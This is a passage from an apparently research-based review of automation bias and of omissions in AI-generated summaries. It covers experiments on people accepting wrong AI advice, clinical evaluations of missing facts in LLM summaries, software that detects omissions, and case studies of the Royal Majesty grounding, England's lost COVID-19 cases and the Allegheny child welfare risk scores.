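The experiment also required half the participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and this extra work led them to reject fewer figures. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. The extra work therefore did not reduce accuracy, although the paper's abstract presents its effect as a harmful shortcut. Reporting an omission in a summary takes more effort than typing a number, because the reader has to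 find the missing fact and write it in, so the effort may well discourage people from reporting gaps too.

### Who accepts wrong advice

Attitudes to AI made more difference than the extra work. About 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Shaw and Nave likewise found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, while people who enjoyed effortful thinking or did better on reasoning tests were less likely to follow them.

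Sceptics are not always better reviewers. They also rejected more correct figures, and their suspicion helped because four of the seven figures were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of wrong figures but rejects 30% of correct ones, while an enthusiast catches 65% and rejects 20%. With four wrong figures in seven, the sceptic is right 73% of the time and the enthusiast 71%. If only one figure in 20 is wrong, the sceptic is right 70% of the time and the enthusiast 79%. An employer with a fairly accurate tool would need to weigh the extra errors a sceptic catches against the extra false alarms.

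Training and background may matter as well. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants tried to identify military targets in a task, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The cadets were less prone than the public to rely on the algorithm too much or too little.

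Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets better at judging when to rely on it, but acknowledge they cannot prove this. The cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, and fewer than half of those the researchers contacted took part. Higher stakes within the experiment are unlikely to explain the cadets' better judgment, because their reward was bonus points worth 0.1% of their course mark.

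Experience also seems to protect specialists to some extent. In the pathology experiment described earlier, Rosbach and colleagues found that people with more professional experience relied less on the AI's estimates, as did people who had been more confident when working alone. People who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Perhaps pathologists who move an estimate toward the AI's figure feel surer because the two then agree, even though they created part of that agreement by adjusting their estimate. If so, asking users how confident they are after they have seen the AI's output would be a poor way to find the cases that need a second look.

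Under time pressure, the pathologists relied on the AI more and their reversals led to larger errors, but the AI still reduced the overall loss of accuracy that time pressure caused. Shaw and Nave found a similar trade-off. Correct chatbot answers made up for some of the accuracy people lost when hurried, while wrong answers reduced accuracy whether or not people were hurried.

### Experts and paid participants

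Much of this evidence comes from people who did a task online for a small payment and had no reason to care about the answer. They might accept wrong advice to finish sooner. If so, the results would be weak evidence about doctors or recruiters.

Ziadeh and Knoche's (2025) review of research on AI systems that explain their advice, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, supports this objection. They identified nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, and two gave specialists tasks unlike their normal work. Among the studies in which specialists did realistic tasks, three found much weaker evidence of bias and the other four found none.

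The pattern is suggestive, but the survey is a weak basis for a general rule. Its groups of five, two and three add up to ten studies, not nine. It also counts studies instead of comparing effect sizes, and a small study of specialists can easily miss a real effect. Most of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present, so the type of task could explain part of the difference.

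Results from experts don't all point the same way either, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Participants | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Share of all aided estimates that got worse when the expert adopted the AI's figure | 7% |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | Fall in score over all six cases, compared with sound advice | 14 points |
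| Shaw and Nave | Participants in the first experiment | Fall in accuracy when the AI was wrong, compared with no AI | 15 points |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care doctors | Share of faulty drafts missed | 67% |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online participants | Share of errors missed when catching them required the rules | 69% |

Experts account for the two lowest figures and one of the two highest. The differences probably have as much to do with what each researcher measured as with who took part. For example, the share of all decisions in which a person gives up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one is

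P(AI is wrong) × P(person is right alone) × P(person gives way).

If an AI is wrong in 20% of cases, experts working alone would get 70% of those cases right, and they give up half of those correct answers when the AI contradicts them, then they switch from a right answer to a wrong one in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 7% of all cases. The overall figure can therefore be low even when experts often defer to wrong advice. An experiment that reported only the cases where the AI was wrong would give a figure of 35% for the same experts.

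The physician trial is strong evidence that wrong advice affects professionals as well as amateurs. Its participants were qualified doctors with training in AI, and their scores dropped by a large amount on a task close to their normal work. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists did much worse when they saw wrong suggestions. Morey and colleagues, who have studied people working with AI in safety-critical settings since 2020, report that bad AI predictions tend to make experts perform worse.

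But the physicians had little at stake because their patients were fictional, as were those in the patient-message experiment. Neither experiment shows how carefully a doctor checks when a mistake could kill someone. They provide more evidence about the effects of expertise than of high stakes.

Experiments that paid people for accuracy give some evidence on whether higher stakes help. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a bonus for finishing in the top 10%, which made no meaningful difference, but the bonus was only £0.75 and most people could not expect to win it. Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. According to Wharton Executive Education, this made people far more likely to question and override wrong advice, although a faulty chatbot still reduced their accuracy. Because the payment and the feedback came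 together, the experiment can't separate their effects. The distinction matters because most professionals have plenty at stake but seldom find out immediately whether they were right.

### False statements and missing ones

In nearly all these experiments, the AI's output contained a false statement, and people had a way to catch it. The puzzle solvers could work through the puzzle again, and the people who checked emissions figures had the table and the rules on the screen. None of the experiments compared the decisions of people who saw an accurate summary with one fact missing to those of people who saw the full version.

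Readers can catch a false statement either because it sounds wrong or because they check the source. A missing fact is less likely to make the text sound wrong. Let n be the chance that the text alone makes a reader suspicious enough to find the fault, v the chance that any other reader opens the source anyway, and d the chance of finding the fault there. The chance of catching it is then

n + (1 − n) × v × d.

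Suppose 30% of readers routinely open the source and 80% of those find the fault, while readers who become suspicious always find it. If a false statement makes half of all readers suspicious, readers catch it 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 62% of the time. If an omission makes only 10% suspicious, they catch it 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. With these invented numbers, an experiment using false statements would make readers seem almost twice as good at catching faults as they are at catching omissions.

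False statements can also do harm in a way that omissions can't, because they give the reader a reason to choose the wrong answer. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, false warnings raised the error rate by more percentage points than missing warnings did. A doctor who asks every patient about allergies before prescribing will probably still ask when a summary doesn't mention any, but may skip the question if the summary wrongly states that the patient has none.

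## Evaluations of what AI summaries leave out

Researchers measure how often AI summaries are incomplete by comparing them with the source records or by asking users what is missing. The best data come from medicine. These evaluations count omissions the AI actually made rather than ones an experimenter planted, but they don't measure how often readers miss them.

### How often something is missing

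*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports comments from ten physicians in San Diego on a tool from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. The tool used a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to summarise patients' notes. In comments on 147 summaries, the physicians reported missing information 46 times and hallucinations 5 times. One summary didn't mention that a patient was having tests for a kidney transplant, even though this was in a note the tool had processed.

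These counts are not error rates, because the physicians wrote down what they happened to notice and nobody compared every summary with its notes line by line. Voluntary feedback can also be sparse. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital pilot in which users rated only 47 of 815 AI responses. Omission was again the most common specific complaint (6 of 16), and hallucination came up once.

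In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) checked summaries more systematically, though they also tested a 2023 version of GPT-4. Two reviewers compared each of 100 summaries with the emergency doctor's note behind it. They found omissions in 47% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and other inaccuracies in 10%. Hallucinations are probably less common in ordinary use, because the researchers had removed identifying details from the notes and about a third of the hallucinations came from the model filling in the blanks.

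The summaries most often left out findings from the physical examination, such as a cut or a heart murmur. One left out a concern about a Tylenol overdose. Most errors had little potential for harm, with an average score of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7. Three scored 4 or more, meaning possible permanent harm, and two of those were omissions. One summary didn't mention that staff had activated the hospital's emergency stroke procedure, and the other left out a measurement of pressure in the eye.

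Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes a 2025 pilot in which 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received AI drafts by email every morning for ten weeks. In feedback on 100 drafts, the physicians noted omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They judged that 88 of the drafts had no potential for harm even without editing.

One draft was rated as likely to cause moderate harm because of an omission. It correctly stated that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but didn't mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and that the oral antibiotics were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A reader could easily have concluded that the original infection still needed treatment. Independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk.

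The 100 drafts were not a random sample. Physicians gave feedback on 40% of the drafts they used and only 7% of those they didn't, so the sample over-represents drafts that seemed good enough to use. The physicians were also treating these patients, which should have made gaps easier for them to spot than for a family doctor who receives the finished summary.

| Evaluation | How people looked for faults | Summaries with omissions | Summaries with hallucinations |
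|---|---|---|---|
| Kahl and colleagues | Physicians commented on what they noticed | At most 31% | At most 3% |
| Williams and colleagues | Two reviewers compared each summary with its source | 47% | 42% |
| Stanford | Physicians gave feedback on drafts during their work | 25% | 2% |

Some published rates look much lower. Kahl and colleagues cite an evaluation of 450 clinical notes with an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. Those rates probably count individual statements instead of whole summaries, which makes a large difference. If a record contains 20 important facts and the software has a 3.45% chance of dropping each one, independently of the others, the chance that it drops at least one is

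1 − 0.9655²⁰ ≈ 50%.

A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise that its tool keeps more than 96% of the important facts, while half its summaries lack one.

### Comparison with human writers

Doctors also leave things out of their summaries. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared AI drafts with doctors' own summaries of the same 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. Without knowing which was which, 22 physicians rated the AI drafts more concise (4.01 versus 3.70 on a five-point scale) and more coherent (4.16 versus 4.01), but less comprehensive (3.72 versus 4.13).

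The AI drafts averaged 2.91 errors each, compared with 1.82 for the doctors' summaries. Omissions made up most of the difference, at 1.75 per AI draft and 0.86 per doctor's summary, while hallucinations were about equally rare in both. Of the 11 errors that reviewers thought could cause permanent harm, 10 were omissions, five by the AI and five by doctors.

The AI summaries left out twice as much, but the reviewers rated the two kinds of summary about equally good overall and had no clear preference. A hospital that only asked its doctors which version they liked would not have learned about the difference in omissions.

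An evaluation at New York University found the opposite on completeness. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), Small, Austrian and colleagues gave ten residents (doctors in specialist training) ten minutes to read a patient's record, then three minutes to improve each of two summaries. An AI had written one and the patient's own doctors had written the other, but the residents didn't know which was which. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text.

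Senior physicians then compared the edited versions and rated the AI versions more complete, by an average of 3 points on a scale from −10 to 10. But they found less fabrication in the doctors' version in 26% of comparisons and in the AI version in only 9.5%, with no difference in the rest. Most of the differences were slight.

Small and colleagues interpret the lighter editing as a sign of better drafts. It may also mean that the residents examined smooth drafts less closely, since some fabrications remained after editing. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, suggest that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may not have been enough to catch subtle errors. The same limit would have made missing facts hard to spot.

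Length may explain why the NYU and UCSF evaluations had different results on completeness. At NYU the AI drafts were longer than the doctors' summaries, averaging 282 words compared with 226, whereas the UCSF reviewers found the AI drafts more concise. A third comparison, of 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital, fits this explanation. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* that the AI versions averaged 124 words and the doctors' versions 204, and that reviewers rated the AI versions less complete. If length is the main reason, a hospital can reduce omissions by asking for longer summaries, but readers will have more to read.

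The Dutch reviewers gave only 20 of the 292 AI summaries (6.8%) a score of 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. That figure probably understates the problem, because the reviewers had no access to the patients' full records and could notice only familiar gaps, such as a missing treatment plan. They also identified no hallucinations, but without the records they had little chance of finding plausible ones.

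AI drafts can also include things that a doctor would have missed. In the Stanford pilot, one draft alerted a physician to a patient's anaemia. The anaemia was not central to the hospital stay, but the patient's regular doctor needed to know about it.

### Notes the software never reads

Some facts are missing from a summary because the software never received them. The San Diego tool could handle only 8,192 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, for the notes and the summary combined. Physicians commented on the limit 27 times. One complained that a summary covered only two notes.

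UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a 284-physician trial of a more recent version of Epic's tool for outpatient clinics. According to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah (2026), the tool summarises at most 24,000 characters or 30 notes. It selects recent notes automatically unless the doctor picks others.

At about six characters per word, including spaces, 24,000 characters is roughly 4,000 words. The emergency notes in the evaluation by Williams and colleagues were typically about 800 words, so five of them would reach the limit. The tool could include 30 notes only if they averaged about 130 words each. If a patient had many recent appointments, those notes might fill the limit and keep an older note about a severe drug reaction from reaching the software.

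Suppliers say more about the notes their software used than about the notes it did not use. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes summaries of "recent notes" with references to where specific details appear. Oracle, another supplier of health records, links each summary to its sources. Akron Children's, a children's hospital, has training slides titled *From Notes to Knowledge* that describe a tool covering the past three years with references. The slides include a reminder for staff to review the content for accuracy.

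References make false statements easier to catch, and a doctor who opens a source note may also find something the summary left out. But no reference leads to a note the software didn't read. These descriptions don't make clear whether the screen shows how many notes the tool skipped. With a line such as "Based on 5 of 212 notes, March to June 2026", the doctor would know where else to look. The San Diego physicians knew about the limit because they were testing the tool, but a doctor who opens an automatic summary between appointments may not know about it.

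The registry entry also states that the tool does not store its summaries in the patient's chart. If a doctor misses something, anyone investigating may be unable to tell from the chart whether the summary mentioned it.

Larger input limits help only with facts the software would otherwise not have received. Kahl and colleagues note that newer models can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. But the Dutch tool read its input notes in full, and some of its summaries still lacked a diagnosis or a treatment plan. In San Diego, too, summaries often left out information that was in a note the software had read.

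Input limits have probably also made the evaluation results look better. Williams and colleagues excluded emergency notes of 3,500 tokens or more, and the UCSF researchers excluded hospital stays with more than 31,000 tokens of notes. The NYU researchers chose stays of four to eight days, partly to avoid the limits. The evaluations therefore provide the least evidence about patients with very long records, whose doctors could benefit most from a summary and perhaps also lose the most if it is incomplete.

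### Why omissions are harder to find than false statements

A reviewer can look for hallucinations by checking each sentence in the summary. This won't reveal missing facts, so to find those the reviewer has to read the source, decide which facts matter and see whether the summary covers each of them.

Checking a summary for omissions takes far more work than checking the statements in it. A summary might have 15 sentences, while the hospital records in one Stanford dataset averaged about 580. Many of those 580 sentences don't belong in any summary, so the reviewer also has to judge whether each one is important enough to include.

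Whether a missing detail counts as an omission depends on who is reading the summary and why the patient has come in. An emergency doctor and a family doctor need different things from the same record, and Kahl and colleagues suspect that some omissions arose because the tool gave the model the same fixed instructions for both. An old knee operation may or may not need to be mentioned, depending on the reason for the visit. A factual error, however, is wrong for every reader, such as a statement that a patient has moderate heart valve disease when the notes describe it as severe.

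### Software that looks for omissions

Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, built a detector that learns what matters from summaries doctors wrote before LLMs were in wide use. It works in three steps:

1. **Predict which sentences matter.** The researchers took 5,000 hospital stays with 2.9 million sentences of notes. An LLM labelled each sentence according to whether the doctor's summary stated it directly (5.9%), reflected it indirectly (30.5%) or did neither (63.5%). A smaller model then learned to predict whether a doctor's summary would reflect a given sentence.
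2. **Keep the top 100.** For a new patient, the smaller model scores every sentence in the notes and keeps the 100 with the highest scores.
3. **Test whether the summary covers each one.** An LLM compares these 100 sentences with the AI summary. Any sentence that the summary neither states nor reflects becomes a possible omission.

The process takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary. The cost stays low because the LLM checks only 100 sentences, however long the record is.

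Lin and colleagues compared OmitEHR with a method that asked an LLM to judge the importance of every sentence. They ran both methods on 25 AI summaries and showed two clinicians each method's ten strongest candidate omissions per summary. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary from OmitEHR and 3.3 from the other method. Both clinicians confirmed an average of 2.8 and 0.7, respectively. The researchers did not test whether flagging these omissions changes doctors' decisions.

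The figure of 5.6 could not exceed ten, because the clinicians saw only ten candidates and did not search the records for others, so it does not estimate how many important facts a summary lacks. It may also be too high, because every candidate came with an AI-written explanation of its context and the researchers included no unimportant sentences to test whether the clinicians would reject them. These weaknesses apply to both methods, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either average.

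Even by the stricter standard, the clinicians confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. Physicians in the Stanford pilot noted omissions in only 25 of 100 drafts, although both projects used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write hospital summaries. The comparison is rough because the patients, the instructions to the model and probably the standards for an omission differed. It still suggests that busy users report only some of the omissions that a reviewer would find when given a list of possible ones to check.

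OmitEHR has its own cut-off and checks only the 100 top-ranked sentences. On average, these contained 52% of the sentences that the doctor's summary reflected. Some of the other 48% presumably repeat the same facts, but an important one could easily be among them. The detector also learns doctors' bad habits. If doctors routinely leave out a patient's living situation, it will rank that information low and won't flag its absence.

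Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, take a different approach to checking whether a summary covers a fact. They change that fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" of schools to "two thirds", and measure how much less likely a language model then finds the same summary. If S is the summary, X the original source and X′ the altered one, the measure is

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′),

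where ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. A summary that mentions three quarters should fit the altered source less well, giving a large Δ. A summary that leaves the figure out should fit both about equally well, giving a Δ near zero.

The researchers tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries, one of which left out a fact that the other included. The score was the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen summary with the omission as more suspicious than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. When the researchers averaged over several altered versions of the source, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83 with four models. The best method that looked only at the text scored 0.64.

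But the measure also responds to wording. When the researchers subtracted the effect of rephrasing the fact without changing its meaning, scores for a simpler version of the method fell from 0.71–0.78 to about 0.6. COVERAGE-TRACE might help with OmitEHR's third step, but someone still has to decide in advance which facts matter.

### Omissions that follow from a narrow request

A model can also leave out a fact because the request was too narrow. Shin tested this with 64 written descriptions of scans, each combining a lung nodule with a life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung. When asked for all significant findings, the four models mentioned the life-threatening finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, OpenAI's GPT-4o mentioned it 8% of the time, GPT-4o mini 9%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 53%. None mentioned it when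 told to report only the nodule.

The models were arguably doing what the user asked, but a request for a detailed work-up of a nodule doesn't rule out a warning about a collapsed lung, and most patients would expect a radiologist to give one. Users of a summary tool may not know what the model was asked to do. The supplier of the Dutch tool keeps the exact instructions secret, although Mehri and colleagues report that the model is instructed to leave out routine or non-critical details.

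Larger models did not reliably do better. In further tests with narrow requests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the dangerous finding at most 9% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave usable responses in only 30 of 48 comparisons and never mentioned the finding in those. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it between 83% and 96% of the time, and 96% of the time even when the instructions explicitly forbade it. Hospitals would therefore need to test the model and instructions they plan to use.

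A test that covered only the requested task would not reveal this kind of omission. In Shin's main experiment, the models completed the nodule work-up 91% of the time, so they would have scored well on such a test while leaving out the most important finding.

Shin also tried a remedy, in which another model checked the narrow report against the original description for critical omissions. It caught the missing finding in all 24 cases, but raised three false alerts in 24 other cases with no dangerous finding. False alerts could be a heavy burden if dangerous omissions are rare. If 20 of every 1,000 reports left out something critical, a checker with the same error rates would flag all 20 and also about 120 that did not, so only about one alert in seven would be real.

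## Evidence from systems in use and from accidents

When a system loses data without warning, the people who rely on it may find out only after something goes wrong. Investigators can then compare what the screen showed with what was true and work out who could have noticed. They did this after a cruise ship ran aground in 1995 and after thousands of COVID-19 cases went missing from England's published figures in 2020.

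### A cruise ship 17 miles off course

On the night of 10 June 1995, the passenger ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. Its officers thought the ship was about 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes. None of the 1,509 people on board was injured, but the accident cost about $7 million. In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the error to a loose cable.

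The cable from the ship's GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. Without satellite data, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and compass heading and doesn't correct for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the bridge. The map display on the main console, which the officers steered by, did not change noticeably. Over the next day and a half the ship drifted west at an average of about half a knot, while the map showed it on its planned route.

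The GPS receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. They expected a receiver without a satellite signal to send blank fields or stop sending data. The receiver's designers assumed that other equipment would check the mark.

The autopilot had a loud alarm for bad position data. It sounded when the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. Once the cable came loose, both positions came from the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed however far the ship drifted. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart always matched the map.

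Other signs were independent of the GPS, or at least showed that it had failed.

| Sign of trouble | Who could notice it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "SOL" and "DR" on the receiver | Officers copying its coordinates every hour | All said they had not seen the letters |
| Position from Loran-C, a land-based radio system | The officers | No deliberate cross-checks, according to the NTSB |
| Shallow water | Anyone on the bridge, if the depth alarm sounded | The alarm was set to 0 metres instead of the usual 3, so it stayed silent |
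| No sign of the second buoy in the shipping lane | The second officer | He told the captain he had seen it |
| High red lights to port, from radio towers on Nantucket | Both lookouts | They told the second officer, who took no action |
| Blue and white water ahead | One lookout | He told the second officer, who took no action |

Some fishermen also noticed a cruise ship where cruise ships did not normally go, and radioed it almost two hours before the grounding. The call did not sound urgent, and the NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer did not respond.

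The second officer's behaviour fits the strong form of automation bias, because he knew of contrary signs and trusted the GPS anyway. He explained that he had reported seeing the missing buoy because he had checked the GPS and it showed the ship on track. The captain had repeatedly asked about the buoys, which was a good way to confirm the ship's position without relying on the map, but the false report made this check ineffective.

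The chief officer, on the previous watch, made a subtler mistake. He saw an object on the radar when and where the map led him to expect the first buoy, so he assumed it was that buoy and took it as confirmation of the map. Glare on the water kept him from checking by eye. The object was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the expected one, that marked a wreck.

The chief officer also testified that he had compared the GPS with Loran-C at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. By then the ship was probably more than ten miles off course, and the NTSB found no evidence of a fault in the Loran-C. He may have misread one of the positions, or he may have remembered what he expected to see instead of what he saw, as the pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues did.

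Earlier brief losses of GPS data had usually made the map jump about and set off the loud alarm. The officers could easily have learned to expect that bad GPS data would be obvious, and so to trust a display that looked normal. The NTSB concluded that they relied on the alarm instead of looking for the letters on the receiver, and that three and a half years of reliable service may have persuaded them that a second source was unnecessary.

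### Missing cases in England's COVID-19 figures

People who followed England's COVID-19 figures had much less to check them against than the officers of the Royal Majesty, who could have looked out of the window. According to Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020), the daily counts published between 25 September and 2 October 2020 left out 15,841 cases. Public Health England (PHE), the national public health agency at the time, found the fault overnight on 2 October.

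Accounts of the technical cause differ. BBC News' *Excel* (2020) blamed an old spreadsheet format that could hold only about 65,000 rows. Each test result took up several rows, so a file had room for about 1,400 cases. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, Baroness Harding, who ran the contact-tracing service, denied that an old format was the cause. She wrote that some Excel files had exceeded a size threshold and so had not uploaded. On either account, results went missing because there were too many for the files.

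A loss of this kind hides growth. If a system can pass on at most 7,000 cases a day, the published count stays at 7,000 even as the true count rises to 8,000, 10,000 and then 12,000. England's system used several files and only some hit the limit, so the real ceiling was less exact, but the effect was similar. According to the Strathspey Herald, the official dashboard showed 6,968 new cases for the UK on 2 October and left out another 4,786, about 41% of the cases that should have appeared that day. According to Harding's letter, three-quarters of all the missing cases were from the last three days of the fault.

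The Eclectic Light Company's *How do you lose 16,000 cases of Covid-19?* (2020) points out that daily cases passed 6,500 on 24 September and then, oddly, hardly changed for a week in the middle of a growing second wave. That plateau was a warning sign that cases were missing, but this is much easier to see in hindsight. At the time, it could have meant that restrictions were working.

Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, plotted the published cases against the number of people who had tested positive by date of test. The gap between the two widened sharply during the fault. But there had always been a gap, because laboratories need time to process and report tests, so people could easily have attributed the mismatch to the usual delay. The Independent reported that, according to the health secretary, officials had recognised the system's weakness in the summer and ordered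 an upgrade in August.

PHE's correction made the figures too high instead of too low. It added the missing cases to the following weekend's totals, which rose to 12,872 on Saturday and 22,961 on Sunday (Medical Xpress, 2020). This time the dashboard carried a note explaining why the figures for those two days were artificially high, so readers knew not to trust the jump, although they still couldn't see the trend.

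The missing cases were a content omission, because the laboratories had the results but the dashboard did not show them. It is harder to show that the dashboard's readers made an omission error. Few of them could have obtained the laboratory records, so by the standard of Jovchevski and colleagues most showed no automation bias. Harding also wrote that the corrected figures did not substantially change the official assessment of the epidemic and would not have affected the evidence for local decisions. She was defending her own service, but there is no clear example of a decision that went wrong because someone believed the published count.

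The same fault did more direct harm by keeping the cases from contact tracers. People who had tested positive received their results as normal, but tracers did not know to call them and warn their contacts. Fetzer and Graeber compared areas of England where more cases had been lost with areas where fewer had, and estimated that the delay in tracing led to at least 125,000 extra infections and 1,500 extra deaths. They advised against taking the size of these estimates at face value.

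Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, followed the affected people and their contacts and found much less harm. Tracing took about three days longer than for other cases at the time. Infections were more common among the contacts of contacts outside the household (7.9% compared with 5.9%), but hospital admissions and deaths did not differ significantly. Deaths were too rare to detect a small difference, and the researchers could count only the contacts that people reported. The comparison between areas would also capture infections among strangers, but its result could also reflect local differences unrelated to the fault. The true harm probably lies between the two estimates, but it is hard to say where with much confidence.

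### Why accident reports cannot give a rate

The two cases show that a display can stay convincing for days after its data are gone, and that qualified people can act on it despite signs that it is wrong. They can't show how often this happens, because investigations usually begin after a failure.

Accident reports can be accurate and still make omission errors look more common than they are, because they leave out the crews who noticed the fault. Suppose 1,000 ships lose their satellite signal without an alarm. On 900 of them, the officers notice within an hour and switch to another source. On the other 100, the officers miss the fault, and five of those ships run aground. Investigators who examine those five will find an omission error every time, although only 10% of all the crews made one. Anyone who took the reports as typical would overestimate the rate tenfold.

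Investigated failures can also understate how often information goes missing. Investigators could find England's missing cases because the laboratories had their own records. If no second record exists, or nobody compares the two, the loss goes unnoticed and is not investigated. For example, an employer may never learn that software placed suitable applicants below a cut-off.

Single cases are also poor evidence about causes. The NTSB blamed the grounding on overreliance, poor training, the design of the equipment and the second officer's failure to act. Changing any one of these might have prevented the accident. A continuous alarm, for example, would probably have alerted the crew on the first afternoon, whatever their attitude to automation. Hindsight also makes causes harder to judge, because investigators already know which of the many lights that night mattered.

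Researchers can learn how often people follow faulty output only if they also have cases in which people didn't follow it. A fault at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania provided such cases.

### Wrong risk scores at a child welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, hotline workers take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records about the family. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home is high enough, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

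For some time after the launch, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs. Database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a parent with a relevant history could appear to have none. Nobody could tell from the score alone that an input was wrong. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculates what the scores should have been and compares them with what workers did. The data cover 11,802 referrals between January 2015 and December 2017, including a period before the tool existed.

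The workers investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool's launch, but their choices matched the risk scores more closely afterwards. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The workers treated cases with the same displayed score differently, so they were not simply deferring to it. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. They also investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that the correct calculation would not have labelled mandatory. They closed the others even though this required a supervisor's approval.

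The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. When workers investigated cases in the 11–15 range whose score was too low, the county later provided services in more than half of them, compared with 15% of the other cases in that range. Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated these cases about as often as correctly scored ones, except at the top of the scale.

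Falsely reassuring scores did little to reassure people at the hotline. The mammogram study would suggest the opposite, because its readers found fewer cancers when the software had not marked them.

The workers need not have known that any score was wrong. Suppose a worker's judgment is a weighted average of the displayed score and the worker's own impression of the case:

judgment = w × displayed score + (1 − w) × own impression.

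Two cases might both have a displayed score of 12. In the first, the score is correct and the worker's own impression is also 12. In the second, the score should be 18, and the worker's impression is 18. If the worker weights the score and the impression equally (w = 0.5), the judgments are 12 and 15, so the worker is more likely to investigate the second case, without suspecting a fault. This would explain how workers could make up for the errors one at a time while the fault kept producing them.

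Averaging depends on workers having their own impression of the case, and these workers had a good basis for one. They heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history when the tool had read it as zero. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, but a retrospective study can't separate the effects. They also question whether people hired after the tool's launch would do as well.

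The tool may also have helped by showing only a score, without the data behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records. An AI summary of a family's history would carry that risk too, because it resembles the record much more than a score does.

The study may exaggerate the workers' skill because the researchers recalculated the scores later, when some of the information had changed for ordinary reasons, such as a different adult being named as the perpetrator. Investigations can produce new information, so some cases may have looked underrated only because workers had investigated them. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected such changes to matter much less than the false zeros. But workers investigated high-risk cases about equally often whatever score they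 saw, which makes it hard to credit the tool with the whole rise from 58% to 71%. Workers do not seem to have followed the scores blindly, but it is less certain that understated scores had no effect on them.

### Recruiters who feel in control

Unlike hotline workers, who hear the caller before they decide, recruiters increasingly first learn about an applicant from an AI's account. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States between September and December 2025 about how they used generative AI and how much control they thought they kept.

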